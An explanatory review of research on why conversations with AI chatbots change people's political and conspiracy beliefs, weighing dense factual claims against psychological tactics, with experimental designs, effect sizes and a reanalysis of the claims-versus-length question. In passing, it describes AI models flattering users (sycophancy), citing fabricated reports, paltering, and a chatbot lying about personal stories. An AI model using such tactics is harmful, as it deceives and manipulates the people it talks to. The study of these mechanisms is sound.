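# What makes AI conversations persuasive: dense evidence or psychological tactics

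## How AI persuasion is measured and how its mechanisms are told apart

AI persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence to change what people believe, want or do. Most current research on it concerns text conversations with large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which learn to produce text by training on vast amounts of writing. In experiments, these conversations have changed people's minds about government policy and weakened their belief in conspiracy theories. Political campaigns and covert influence operations also reportedly use AI to hold text conversations with voters, as Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues note in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026).

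A short conversation with an AI typically shifts average opinion by several percentage points. Researchers disagree about why. The answer matters in practice because someone unmoved by flattery may still be unable to answer thirty factual claims made in fifteen minutes.

### The standard experiment

Nearly all the evidence comes from one kind of survey experiment. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) used it in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* to test 19 models on nearly 77,000 UK adults, and other teams have since adopted their procedure. Participants from an online panel first write a short text, which researchers use to screen out careless respondents. Software then picks a political issue at random for each participant, who rates it on three sliders from 0 to 100. In the wording given by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) in *Toward Meaningful Transparency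 for AI Chatbots*, participants rate how far they support the policy, whether it would be a bad idea, and whether it would have good consequences. Researchers reverse the "bad idea" score, so that 30 becomes 70, and average the three scores to measure the participant's attitude.

The participant explains that attitude in a text box, then starts a chat with a model instructed to argue for a given position. The chat runs for two to ten turns, each made up of one message from the participant and one reply. In the 2025 study, it lasted seven turns and nine minutes on average. The participant then sees the same three sliders again.

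People's second rating of a belief often differs from their first for reasons that have nothing to do with the AI. Writing down their reasons can prompt second thoughts. People whose first rating was unusually high, partly by chance, also tend to give a lower one the next time, an effect called regression to the mean. So the experiment needs a control group that chats with an AI about something neutral. *DeliberationBench* (2026), a study of how far chatbots shift users' views, used travel as the neutral topic. It included a control group partly because half of its twelve topics concerned chatbots, and merely talking to one might change a person's view of them. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), a study of conspiracy beliefs, used three neutral topics (cats versus dogs, firefighters and the American medical system) so that its results would not depend on one arbitrary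 choice. Everyone in its analysis had started at or above the midpoint of the belief scale, so regression to the mean would tend to lower their second ratings. Belief in the control group fell by 1.4 points, although nobody had argued against it.

The persuasive effect is the average opinion after a persuasive conversation minus the average in the control group, in percentage points (pp) on the 0–100 scale. Here is a small example with invented ratings, four people to a group:

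| Conversation | Ratings before | Average | Ratings after | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive | 30, 45, 50, 75 | 50 | 42, 55, 58, 77 | 58 |
| Neutral | 35, 40, 55, 70 | 50 | 36, 42, 57, 73 | 52 |

Ratings in the persuaded group rose by 8 points, but ratings in the neutral group also rose by 2 points without any persuasion, so the persuasive effect is 58 − 52 = 6 pp.

Real groups never start at exactly the same average, so researchers also adjust for the first rating, usually with a regression of the form

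after = a + b × before + effect × group,

where "group" is 1 for a persuasive conversation and 0 for a neutral one. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's data b was 0.70. A group that began 2 points ahead would on that account alone finish 1.4 points ahead, and the regression takes this out of the estimate.

A study's "control group" may also have been exposed to the persuasive chatbot. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, every participant faced the same chatbot, and the control group was the one that saw no label or warning. That group's ratings rose by 12.6 points, which corresponds to the 8 in the table, not the 6.

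### Percentage points, percent and people

If one model has an effect of 6 percentage points (pp) and another has an effect of 9 pp, the second is 3 pp, or 50 percent, more persuasive. People tend to repeat the larger number more often. In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, one set of persuasion instructions produced an effect of 10.60 pp, and a bare instruction to be as persuasive as possible produced 8.34 pp. The gap is a little over 2 pp, or 27 percent.

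Neither figure gives the share of people who changed their views. An effect of 6 pp could mean that everyone moved 6 points, or that one person in ten moved 60 and the rest didn't move. Some studies therefore also count the people who cross from one side of the scale to the other. In the first experiment of Costello and colleagues, belief in the main treatment group fell by 10.9 points on average, and 16.5 percent of those who started on the "true" side of the scale ended on the "false" side.

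Study design also affects the size of the measured effect. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) estimated an average effect of 9.4 pp across all participants but 15.2 pp among those who initially disagreed, who had more room to move. *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) reports an experiment in which the AI always argued against the participant's starting view, with scores reversed where necessary so that higher meant closer to the AI's side. Its results should therefore be compared with the 15.2 pp estimate, not the 9.4. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr deliberately chose 60 issues on which earlier chatbots had been relatively persuasive. Not all studies measure opinion. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only seven studies that met its criteria, and their measures included attitude change, intentions, compliance, policy support and how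 effective people judged a message to be. Some of these are much closer to actual behaviour than others.

### The candidate mechanisms

Suppose the issue is a charge for driving into a city centre, and the participant is a nurse who opposes it because she drives to a night shift. An AI could try to win her support in several ways.

- Volume of claims: the AI gives her a dozen figures on traffic, air quality and bus times within a few minutes. The number of fact-checkable claims in one conversation, meaning statements that evidence could show to be true or false, is its information density. How much text a persuader can produce in a given time is its throughput.
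- Tailored counterargument: the AI replies that the charge would end at seven in the evening, before her shift starts. The reply answers the reason she has just given.
- Microtargeting: the AI has data on her age, party and personality, and from these it picks the argument about small businesses over the one about the climate.
- Rapport: the AI asks about her shifts and listens without judging, so that she feels liked and understood. Deep canvassing, a technique from doorstep campaigning, combines such listening with open questions and an exchange of personal stories.
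- Flattery, which AI researchers also call sycophancy: the AI praises her objection as unusually perceptive, whatever its merits.
- Moral reframing: she cares about loyalty and tradition, so the AI presents the charge as a way to protect the old town.
- Stories and emotion: the AI describes a child with asthma who lives on the busiest street.
- Fabricated evidence: the AI cites a hospital report that does not exist. A close relative is selective truth, or paltering, where the AI mentions only the cities in which such a charge worked.

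Researchers explain AI persuasion in different ways. One view credits the claims themselves, because a model can give a person more relevant evidence, faster, than a human could. Another credits psychological tactics such as rapport, flattery, moral reframing, stories and personal targeting. This view draws on a theory of two routes to persuasion, in which people sometimes weigh arguments and sometimes rely on cues such as how much they like the speaker. A third view holds that the answer depends on the outcome and the audience, since a message that shifts an opinion may not produce a donation, and a method that works on a casual listener may not work on an expert.

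### Instructing, removing and measuring

To find out which mechanism matters, researchers can instruct the model to use a mechanism, remove that mechanism, or measure how much of it appears in conversations they haven't altered.

The effect of instructions is the simplest to isolate. In each conversation of the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues randomly gave the model one of eight strategies: facts and evidence, deep canvassing, storytelling, moral reframing, appeals to what other people think, the rhetoric of parliamentary debates, a free choice among all the others, or a bare instruction to be persuasive. They also tested personal targeting by randomly supplying or withholding the participant's first rating and written reasons and, in later experiments, details such as age, party and trust in AI. Because assignment is random, the groups are alike on average in everything else, so a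 difference in their final ratings can be attributed to what the model was given.

This shows the effect of an instruction as one model carries it out. If storytelling does badly, stories may not be very persuasive, or the model may tell them poorly. Models also follow instructions imperfectly. When Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked for shorter messages, some models consistently overshot the target length and others consistently undershot it.

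Removal starts with a conversation already known to be effective. Costello and colleagues changed one feature of such a conversation at a time, a method that machine-learning researchers call ablation. In one version the AI had to persuade without facts or reasoned argument. In others it was told only to inform, or to keep its replies short. Further versions warned participants that the AI would try to change their minds, presented the exchange as a debate, or replaced the dialogue with a single message. If the effect shrinks, the missing feature contributed to it; if the effect holds up, the feature was not necessary, though it might still help in other combinations. A truth constraint, which tells the AI to persuade only with accurate claims, is also a removal because it takes out fabrication.

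Removing one ingredient, however, usually changes others too. The short version had about half the words and a third fewer claims, but it also lost much of its warmth. The version without facts also lost citations and precise detail, and Costello and colleagues warn against assuming that it removed only the facts. Sample size is another limit. Each comparison in their first experiment had an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 6 to 7 points, more than half of the full effect, so an ingredient worth 2 points could easily go unnoticed. Finding no significant difference is therefore only weak evidence that an ingredient doesn't matter. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr addressed this by setting a margin of 3.7 points in advance and treating two groups as equivalent only if the whole 90 percent confidence interval for the difference fell inside it.

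Hackenburg and colleagues removed something less obvious in 2026, namely speed and length. Their AI normally wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while expert human debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. To make the AI write like the debaters, they delayed its replies and reset its target length every day by the formula

next target = (E − p × M) / (1 − p),

where E is the average length they wanted, M the model's average so far, and p the share of the conversations already collected. If E is 51 words and the model has averaged 60 over the first 40 percent of conversations, the next target is (51 − 24) / 0.6 = 45 words. By the end the slowed AI averaged 55. A cap like this limits the number of claims, but also the room for stories, empathy and everything else.

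The remaining method is to measure a mechanism and test whether it correlates with the effect. Costello and colleagues had a model score the AI's opening message in each conversation on 16 strategies, from "none" to "high", and then tested which scores predicted a larger change in belief. This method takes little effort and can cover mechanisms that nobody thought to vary. It is also the weakest of the three, because the amount of the mechanism each person receives is not randomly assigned, so a hidden common cause, or confounder, may have produced both the mechanism and the change of mind. For instance, a curious participant asks more questions, so her chat runs longer and contains more claims, and she may also be readier to change her mind. Claims and persuasion would then rise together even if the claims had no effect.

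One partial remedy is to compare averages between randomly assigned instructions instead of individual chats, as Hackenburg and colleagues did in 2025. Random assignment spreads curious people evenly across the instructions. But an instruction to use facts may also change the AI's tone, confidence or length of reply, and these changes can confound the comparison. Costello and colleagues acknowledge that their own analysis of claims carries "a weaker causal warrant than the experimental contrasts". Participants' own accounts are further weakened because they usually come after the change of mind. Someone the AI has just convinced may remember it as well informed and understanding because it convinced them.

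### Counting and checking claims

Measuring information density requires counting claims, which is impractical by hand across tens of thousands of conversations. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues therefore used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to extract every fact-checkable claim from each AI message, which yielded 466,769 claims from 668,823 messages. A version of the same model with web search then rated each claim from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate), with a short justification and links to its sources. The researchers counted claims that scored above 50 as accurate.

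To test the procedure, two professional fact-checkers assessed 198 of the messages. Their figures correlated with the machine's at 0.87 for the number of claims and 0.84 for the claims' accuracy, where 1 is the maximum. These correlations are good, but they show only that the two sides rank messages alike. A model that found exactly half as many claims as the humans in every message would still score 1. All 198 messages came from a single version of GPT-4o. They were also chosen to spread evenly from none to ten claims and from wholly false to wholly true, which makes a high correlation easier to reach than among ordinary messages, most of which contain one claim or none.

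The share of claims counted as inaccurate also depends on the cut-off at 50. When Rauchfleisch and Jungherr ran the same procedure on their own chats, 545 of 12,681 claims (4.3 percent) were counted as inaccurate, and 284 of those had scored exactly 50. Had 50 counted as accurate, the share would have dropped to about 2 percent. They checked their claims in August 2026, more than a year after the original study, and point out that some of the difference between the two sets of results may come from what was online when each check was run.

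Counting claims also gives every claim equal weight. Costello and colleagues sorted the claims in their first experiment by type and found that 47 percent were specific empirical statements, while 24 percent had little or no bearing on the dispute, such as the remark that Kennedy and his killer were taken to the same hospital. Accuracy scores don't reflect what an AI leaves out, because each claim is scored separately. An AI that tells the nurse about four cities where a charge cut traffic, and omits the cities where it did not, could score close to 100 on every claim.

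## The case that psychological tactics do the work

A chatbot that lists a dozen facts in a few minutes usually also thanks the person for explaining their view, finds something reasonable in it and stays polite even when the person is rude. Researchers who count only the facts may attribute a change of mind to them when the chatbot's manner caused it. Long before chatbots existed, psychologists had reasons to suspect that manner could change minds, and some of the best evidence comes from doorstep conversations in which arguments alone had no detectable effect.

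### Two routes to a changed mind

The best-known theory behind this view is the elaboration likelihood model, which the psychologists Petty and Cacioppo (1986) laid out in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*. "Elaboration" is their term for careful thought about the arguments in a message, such as checking them against what one already knows. It ranges from no thought to a full examination of every argument. People who do a lot of it take the central route, where whether they change their minds depends on the merits of the arguments. People who do little of it may still change their minds by the peripheral route, because of a cue that requires no study of the arguments, such as a pleasant mood or a likeable or expert speaker.

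How much people elaborate depends on their motivation and ability. They are more motivated when an issue affects them personally or they enjoy thinking things through. Knowing the subject increases their ability, and distraction reduces it. The model predicts that as motivation or ability falls, cues matter more and arguments matter less. It also predicts that opinions formed by the central route last longer, guide behaviour better and resist later counterarguments better.

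Suppose the nurse who opposes the driving charge will have to pay it every night from next month. Under Petty and Cacioppo's model, she would pick apart a weak argument, however charming the chatbot. If the charge is for a city she has never visited, a friendly tone and an air of expertise may be enough to persuade her. Participants in the standard AI experiment don't choose their issue, so many of them probably have little at stake. But a strong interest doesn't make people impartial, and Petty and Cacioppo allow for biased elaboration, in which someone thinks hard mainly to defend the opinion they already hold.

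Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, tested the model on 145 students at the University of Missouri. The students heard a recording in favour of a compulsory exam before graduation. The researchers varied three things at random:

- Relevance: the university might introduce the exam the following year, or in ten years.
- Source: the report came from a class at a local high school, or from a commission chaired by a Princeton professor.
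- Argument quality: the recording gave eight strong arguments with statistics and data, or eight weak ones that leaned on opinion and anecdote. One weak argument was that a friend of the author had taken such an exam and now held a prestigious academic post.

Argument quality had more effect on students who might have to take the exam. The source had more effect when the exam was ten years off, and the expert won significantly more agreement than the high school class only in that case. Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann found the same pattern in advertising. In their *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, sports celebrities helped sell a product mainly to people with little interest in it.

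The source effect in the Missouri experiment only just reached statistical significance. The test is also somewhat circular, because the researchers picked the strong arguments from those that had drawn favourable thoughts in a trial run. The experiment shows that interested listeners respond more to arguments of this kind, but not what makes an argument good or whether listeners would notice a false one.

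*Understanding the impact of persuasion techniques in climate change mis- and disinformation* describes two other theories. In the heuristic-systematic model, people can think carefully and use mental shortcuts at the same time. The unimodel treats arguments and cues as one kind of information that people judge by its relevance. Either may suit AI conversations better than a choice between two routes, since a chatbot often gives reassurance and statistics in the same reply.

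### Doorstep conversations with and without the stories

Kalla and Broockman (2019), in *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation*, offer a different reason why facts might fail. Giving way to an argument can threaten people's self-image. They have to admit a mistake, and they may find themselves at odds with their party or feel manipulated. An explicit argument also gives them more to rebut than a story does, and a non-judgemental listener makes it easier to concede a point.

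To test this, Kalla and Broockman worked with community organisations whose canvassers visited voters in Tennessee and California before the 2018 midterm elections. In the full conversation about unauthorised immigrants, canvassers asked for the voter's opinion, talked about immigrants they knew, and asked about a time when someone had shown the voter compassion. They didn't criticise anything the voter said. Then they corrected common misconceptions and gave arguments for more welcoming policies. An abbreviated version kept the corrections and arguments but left out the exchange of stories. A third group of voters had a one-minute chat about something unrelated.

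The canvassers reached 2,374 people, and the researchers surveyed them about a week, a month and four and a half months later. They reported effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers are spread, usually written as *d*. If answers on a 0–100 scale had a standard deviation of 25 points, a *d* of 0.08 would be 2 points. Averaged over the three surveys, the effects were:

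| Version | Everyone who came to the door | People who began the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Abbreviated | 0.02 | 0.03 |

The figures in the middle column are lower because they include people who shut the door almost immediately. If a third of people do this and don't change their minds, the average effect is two thirds of the effect on those who stay.

The effect of the abbreviated version could easily have been zero, and the difference between the two versions was statistically significant. The full conversation also raised the share of pro-immigrant policies that people strongly supported from 29 to 33 percent. These effects are small, but they are typical of what campaigners can hope for on a divisive issue, and they lasted through weeks of hostile campaign messages.

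This is good evidence that something in the exchange mattered, but the full conversations averaged 11 minutes and the abbreviated ones 5. Kalla and Broockman reply that filling the missing minutes with other material would have created a new difference between the groups. They add that a longer conversation did no better than a shorter one in their next experiment. A more serious problem for the comparison with AI is the quality of the arguments. The canvassers were 25 years old on average, had never tried to reduce prejudice in this way before, and had about five minutes to make a standard case. Their failure is weak evidence about a chatbot that answers each objection with specific figures.

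In Kalla and Broockman's next experiment, canvassers in four cities showed voters a video in which a transgender woman describes how a restaurant manager tried to make her use the men's toilet. With some voters, they also exchanged personal stories. Each version had an effect of 0.08, although the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a meaningful difference between them. The effect persisted after the researchers showed voters an opposing advertisement halfway through the follow-up surveys. A telephone version without the video had an effect of 0.04. All these effects are smaller than the 0.16 the researchers had found earlier in South Florida, where the organisers had more experience with long conversations.

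These experiments tested deep canvassing as a package, so they can't show whether the stories or the listening mattered. *Listen for a change?* reports a field experiment that varied the two independently. Trained canvassers held video calls of about ten minutes with 1,485 Americans about unauthorised immigration. In some calls they told a persuasive story about an undocumented immigrant, in some they practised attentive, non-judgmental listening, and in others they did both or neither. The story reduced prejudice and changed policy attitudes, and the change was still there five weeks later. Good listening improved people's opinion of the canvasser and made them think more about the conversation, but the story worked just as well without it. This casts some doubt on the idea that people change their minds because they feel heard.

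Kalla and Broockman (2023), in *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?*, distinguish several uses of stories and report support for "perspective-getting", in which people hear about the experiences of someone from the group in question. On this evidence, deep canvassing could work by giving people a kind of information, told as a story instead of a statistic.

### Speaking to the other side's values

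Moral reframing is based on the observation that political opponents often argue from different values. In research on American politics, liberals tend to stress care and fairness, while conservatives give more weight than liberals to loyalty, authority and purity. An argument for a liberal policy may therefore persuade more conservatives if it appeals to loyalty.

Social psychologists have tested this with short opinion articles. Conservatives who read that same-sex couples are proud and patriotic Americans supported same-sex marriage more than those who read an article about equal rights, by roughly half a point on a five-point scale. They also supported it more than conservatives who read about the history of skiing, though that difference was barely statistically significant. Similarly, liberals supported military spending more after reading that the armed forces help poor people get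 ahead than after reading about national strength.

These experiments guess people's values from their politics and may guess wrong. Reinero, Sinclair and colleagues asked people directly about their values in three experiments with 3,455 participants and found that most liberals and most conservatives had the same top value, care and compassion. Climate messages that appealed to each person's own top value modestly increased measures such as concern about climate change. If a persuader must know the individual's values, a conversation has an advantage over a leaflet because the persuader can ask about them.

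*Personalizing Moral Reframing in Interpersonal Conversation* reports a field experiment built on that advantage, with 52 canvassers and 1,034 voters. Canvassers for Planned Parenthood of Northern New England, a reproductive health organisation, listened for each voter's moral values and fitted their appeals to them. The conversations had large effects on people's interest in taking action, but there was only some evidence that they changed people's views on policy. An earlier study of long canvassing conversations about abortion had found no effect on attitudes. Moral reframing may therefore be better at mobilising people than at converting them, which fits the view that whether tactics or evidence matter more depends on the outcome measured.

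### Beliefs that serve a purpose

Another argument for tactics is that people would lose something by giving up certain beliefs, and conspiracy theories are the usual example. Costello, Pennycook and Rand summarise this argument in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* before they challenge it. A conspiracy theory can give people a feeling of control, certainty, security or uniqueness, and it can tie them to a group. On this view, people who get these benefits have a motive to ignore evidence against the theory, and facts should achieve little until something else meets the need.

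Kerem Oktar, a cognitive scientist at Princeton, discussed AI debunking with the science magazine Nautilus. He wouldn't expect information alone to have "a large and robust effect" on beliefs that bind people to their family, religion or political group, because giving up such a belief strains those relationships. He calls these beliefs "functional". He also describes people who regard some questions as unknowable in principle. Someone who thinks the climate is too complex for science to understand can dismiss any amount of climate data.

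In an earlier study, Costello and colleagues tested whether facts fail to change belief in conspiracy theories. They had 2,190 people describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it, and a chatbot built on GPT-4 Turbo tried to refute that evidence in three rounds of conversation. Belief fell by 16.8 percentage points more than in the control group in the first experiment and by 12.3 points more in the second. The researchers followed participants in the first experiment for two months and found no significant rebound, as we would expect under the elaboration likelihood model if people had weighed the arguments. The effect was smaller, at 5.8 points (95 percent confidence interval 0.3 to 11.4), among participants who said the theory was extremely important to their view of the world.

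These results are evidence that facts can shift such beliefs, but facts may still work less well on them than on other beliefs. The chatbot was also friendly and built rapport while it argued, according to Nautilus. The writer and former poker champion Annie Duke suggested that people are more open-minded with an AI because they don't see it as a human opponent. Costello replied that the method works just as well when participants think they are talking to a person. That answers Duke's point but leaves open how much the friendliness contributed.

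### Why a chatbot might be good at this

Deep canvassing is hard work for people. The organisations in Kalla and Broockman's first experiment spent about two months preparing, including six weeks testing different questions on voters. Canvassers then had to find people at home and listen to hostile remarks without showing disapproval. A chatbot can hold the same conversation with thousands of people at once and stay patient throughout.

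People are also bad at moral reframing, which means arguing for a position by appealing to the audience's moral values. When researchers asked liberals to write arguments for same-sex marriage that would convince conservatives, with a chance of a cash prize for success, only 9 percent appealed to a value that conservatives hold more strongly than liberals do. About a third contradicted such a value. Conservatives did no better when they wrote for liberals. Most people recognised the reframed argument as more persuasive when they saw it, but a few said they still wouldn't use it. A language model can argue from almost any moral outlook on request.

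Chatbots may also have a good deal of information about their users. Some store details from earlier conversations, and a campaign could add the kind of data used in microtargeting. Training can also make a model flatter users without anyone asking for it, because developers adjust their models partly according to people's ratings of the replies, and people tend to like replies that agree with them.

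The weakest part of this case is the exchange of personal stories. A canvasser can describe a friend who crossed the border, but a chatbot that claims to have such a friend is lying. It could still pass on someone else's true story, and the video experiment suggests that this may be enough.

### Persuasion and manipulation

Not every psychological tactic is manipulative. Rational persuasion offers relevant reasons and honest evidence that people are free to examine and reject. Manipulation gets around that examination or exploits a weakness in it, for example through guilt, false urgency or insincere praise.

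Whether a tactic is manipulative is a separate question from whether it relies on evidence or psychology. An invented hospital report looks like evidence but is manipulative. Trusting a doctor about a medicine is a peripheral shortcut, and often a sensible one. A true story can tell people something that a statistic leaves out. Deep canvassing is harder to classify. The canvassers say openly what they support, but Kalla and Broockman expect stories to work partly because people absorbed in them are less critical.

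### What the tactics view predicts

The tactics view has two versions, which predict different results. If warmth and apparent expertise persuade by acting as cues, they should work best on people who know or care little about the issue, and the effect should fade. If stories and a non-judgmental manner persuade by making people less defensive, they should matter most for beliefs tied to a person's identity, and the change could last for months, as it did after the doorstep conversations. Cues would do little to persuade an expert with a public position to defend, but she might still respond to a persuader who lets her change her mind without embarrassment.

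Both versions differ from the evidence view, which credits the claims themselves, on what should happen when researchers alter a conversation:

| Change | If evidence does the work | If tactics do the work |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the facts, keep the warmth and stories | Most of the effect disappears | Most of the effect remains |
| Remove the warmth and stories, keep the facts | Most of the effect remains | Most of the effect disappears |
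| Tell the AI to use stories, listening or reframing instead of facts | The effect shrinks | The effect grows |
| Add more facts in the same tone | The effect grows | The effect barely changes |

The last row is less clear-cut because Petty and Cacioppo list the number of arguments among their peripheral cues. Someone who hasn't thought about any of the arguments can still notice that there are a lot of them, which is why the Missouri experiment gave every student exactly eight. If an AI becomes more persuasive as it makes more claims, its listeners may be weighing the claims or may just be impressed by the quantity. An experiment could test this by adding weak claims to a conversation. These should make listeners more persuaded if they respond to quantity but not if they weigh the claims, and might even make a well-informed listener less persuaded.

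## Whether the number of claims is the cause

Chatbots that make more claims tend to be more persuasive. Across the eight persuasion strategies that Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) compared, each additional fact-checkable claim was associated with a 0.30 percentage point increase in persuasive effect. But they randomly assigned the strategy, not the number of claims, so the association may not be causal. In the most direct test, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured how much more persuasive AI was than skilled humans, then removed its advantage in speed and length to see how much of the lead remained.

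### AI against five kinds of human persuader

In three experiments on political attitudes, software matched each participant in real time with an AI or a human persuader. Each pair discussed one of ten British policy questions, such as whether to keep the monarchy, legalise assisted dying or raise the state pension age. The researchers didn't tell participants which kind of partner they had. The persuasive conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes.

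All the AI models in these experiments were instructed to rely on information, because that strategy had done best in 2025. The results therefore show how a fact-heavy AI compares with humans, but not how one that told stories or practised deep canvassing would have done.

The researchers recruited strong human opponents and offered most of them prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters also chose the ten policy positions, voting for the ones they expected to argue best.

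| Persuaders | Selection and preparation | Persuasive effect (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Instructed to use facts and evidence | 12.9 |
| Random laypeople (132) | Online survey workers, no preparation | 4.7 |
| Selected laypeople (87) | Best performers among 1,154 people in a four-round persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Professional canvassers (19) | Median of about 10,000 career conversations, issues a week ahead | 6.9 |
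| Elite debaters (56) | Semi-finalists or better at major international competitions, about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| Coached debaters (43 of the 56) | A further 8 hours with a coaching tool built around the AI | 9.7 |

In the first two experiments, the best individual estimate was 9.9 pp, for a coached debater, compared with 13.9 pp for the AI. Estimates for individuals are noisy, but only three of the 318 were significantly above the AI's, when chance alone would have produced about 16 if everyone had been as persuasive as the AI.

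The canvassers' work depends on getting along with strangers. If rapport were the main cause of persuasion, they might have beaten the debaters, who win with evidence, but their average was slightly lower. However, the confidence intervals overlap (5.4 to 8.5 percentage points for canvassers and 6.8 to 9.7 for debaters), and the canvassers could not use their voices or faces in a text chat.

The chat software also slowed the human persuaders down. It blocked copying and pasting to keep out AI-generated text, and stopped them from typing while they waited for a reply. A campaigner who could paste in prepared answers would be faster.

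### Slowing the AI down

In the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) added a version of the AI that worked at roughly the debaters' pace, with messages of about 55 words instead of the usual 294 and an average delay of 92 seconds instead of almost none. These limits reduced the number of fact-checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12.

The constrained AI was 4.2 percentage points (pp) less persuasive than the unconstrained one (95 percent confidence interval 2.8 to 5.5). The unconstrained AI was 4.1 pp more persuasive than the coached debaters, while the difference between the constrained AI and the debaters was 0.0 pp (−1.7 to 1.6).

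Hackenburg and colleagues think the constraint worked mainly by limiting information, and they give two kinds of evidence. The first is participants' ratings. When the AI was constrained, ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much people had learned each fell by about 11.8 points. Ratings of feeling understood and of enjoyment fell by 6.8 and 6.4 points, while ratings of how human the AI seemed rose by 7.5 points.

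These ratings show that participants noticed the loss of information. They are weaker evidence of what persuaded participants, because people gave the ratings after the conversation. The constraint also lowered ratings of feeling understood by more than half as much as it lowered ratings of argument strength, so the same ratings could support the view that rapport persuades people.

The other evidence comes from comparing 13 human and AI conditions. The researchers plotted each condition's average persuasive effect against the logarithm of its average number of claims, and a straight line fitted the points with an R² of 0.89, meaning it accounted for 89% of the variation between them. They also ran a regression that included both the number of claims and whether the persuader was human. With the constrained AI excluded, human persuaders differed from AI by only −0.9 pp (−3.0 to 1.1) after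 adjusting for the number of claims, so humans and AI seemed to get about the same persuasion from the same number of claims.

An R² of 0.89 is weaker evidence than it appears, because it describes averages over hundreds of conversations, which hide most of the differences between individual people. The separate figure for humans, also 0.89, rests on only four kinds of persuader, and with four points a correlation at least that strong would occur by chance about 6 percent of the time. The four groups also differ in much more than the number of claims they make. A debating champion makes more claims than a random survey worker, but she probably also chooses better arguments, writes more clearly and tries harder.

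### What else the constraint changed

The constraint is stronger evidence than the correlation because the researchers randomly assigned it. But it made the replies shorter, slower and less dense with claims, and any of these changes could have reduced the effect.

Conversations with the constrained AI averaged 6.4 turns, against 6.5 for the unconstrained AI, so participants didn't leave early out of boredom. Multiplying turns by words per message gives a rough total of 350 words per conversation with the constraint and 1,900 without it. The constraint cut the total number of words by about 82 percent but the number of claims by only about 68 percent, so the constrained AI made a claim about every 29 words, compared with every 52 for the unconstrained AI.

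The version with more tightly packed facts was less persuasive, which counts against the idea that persuasion depends on how many facts an AI fits into each sentence. Either the total number of claims matters, or the other words do. In a 294-word message, an AI has room to explain why a figure is relevant, answer the participant's objection and acknowledge their worry, while in 55 words it has to choose among these.

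The delay itself could affect persuasion. A participant who waits 92 seconds has time to lose interest or think of a counterargument. But the wait might also make the AI more persuasive, because it would seem to be thinking.

A cleaner experiment would vary the number of claims and message length separately, and set the delay independently of both. Some participants would get long messages with many claims, some long messages with few, and some short messages with few. If persuasion depends on the number of claims, a long message explaining two facts should persuade about as well as a short message with the same two facts.

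### What the claim counts predict

Even without that experiment, the published averages allow a rough check. Suppose the number of claims is the whole cause and that what matters is the proportional change, as in the researchers' logarithmic plot. The constraint then gives the strength of the relationship:

4.2 / ln(37 / 12) = 4.2 / 1.13 ≈ 3.7 pp per log unit,

where one log unit means multiplying the number of claims by about 2.7.

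Coaching offers a way to test this figure. The coaching tool let debaters chat with the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, and look up what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they wrote 19 percent more words per message and made 1.6 more claims per conversation (a 54 percent rise). Their persuasive effect rose by 1.0 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (−0.5 to 2.5).

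This result is at most weak evidence against the claims account, because the experiment was too small to distinguish the predicted gain from zero. The debaters made 54% more claims and gained almost nothing, but the account predicts a gain of only 3.7 × ln(1.54) ≈ 1.6 pp. Both that gain and zero fall well inside the interval.

Comparing the coached debaters with the constrained AI reveals a larger problem. If the 1.6 claims that coaching added are a 54 percent rise, the debaters made about 3 claims per conversation before coaching and about 4.6 after it. The constrained AI made about 12, so it should have beaten them by 3.7 × ln(12 / 4.6), or about 3.6 pp. It tied with them, and the interval for the difference ends at 1.6 pp.

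The discrepancy remains after allowing for uncertainty in the 3.7. With the lower end of the interval for the constraint's effect, 2.8 pp instead of 4.2, the predicted lead is still 2.4 pp. The researchers' own regression also suggests a discrepancy. When it includes the constrained AI, it estimates that humans are 1.4 pp more persuasive than AI at the same number of claims (−0.1 to 3.0), just short of statistical significance.

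Other assumptions fit better. If every claim adds the same amount, the constraint implies 4.2 / 25 ≈ 0.17 pp per claim. If the total number of words matters instead of claims, it implies about 2.5 pp per log unit of words. The coached debaters averaged 4.7 turns of about 61 words, or roughly 290 words per conversation, which is close to the constrained AI's 350. The table shows what each assumption predicts. All three reproduce the 4.2 pp effect of the constraint because their slopes are calculated from it.

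| Comparison | Claims, by proportion | Claims, equal amounts | Words, by proportion | Observed (95 percent interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters after coaching, compared with before | 1.6 pp | 0.3 pp | 0.4 pp | 1.0 pp (−0.5 to 2.5) |
| Constrained AI, compared with coached debaters | 3.6 pp | 1.2 pp | 0.5 pp | 0.0 pp (−1.7 to 1.6) |

The words column assumes that coaching didn't change the number of turns. These figures are rough estimates from averages, and they aren't enough to choose between the last two assumptions. But they show that length explains the tie at least as well as the number of claims does. The two sides were closely matched on length, as the constraint was meant to ensure, but not on the number of claims.

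The idea that each claim adds an equal amount of persuasion doesn't fit well with the results for human debaters. Elite debaters were 3.6 pp more persuasive than random laypeople. At 0.17 pp per claim, that gap would take about 21 extra claims, but the debaters made only about three in total. Skill clearly matters among humans, whether in choosing claims, presenting them or arguing without checkable claims.

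That last possibility may explain part of the mismatch. The argument that nobody should inherit public office is a reason to abolish the monarchy, but the fact-checking software doesn't count it as a claim. Many of the ten questions depend on values like this. People also tend to write more vaguely than AI models, so the software may miss some claims in human messages even if it finds them easily in a chatbot's. The 2025 validation by professional fact-checkers used only messages from GPT-4o.

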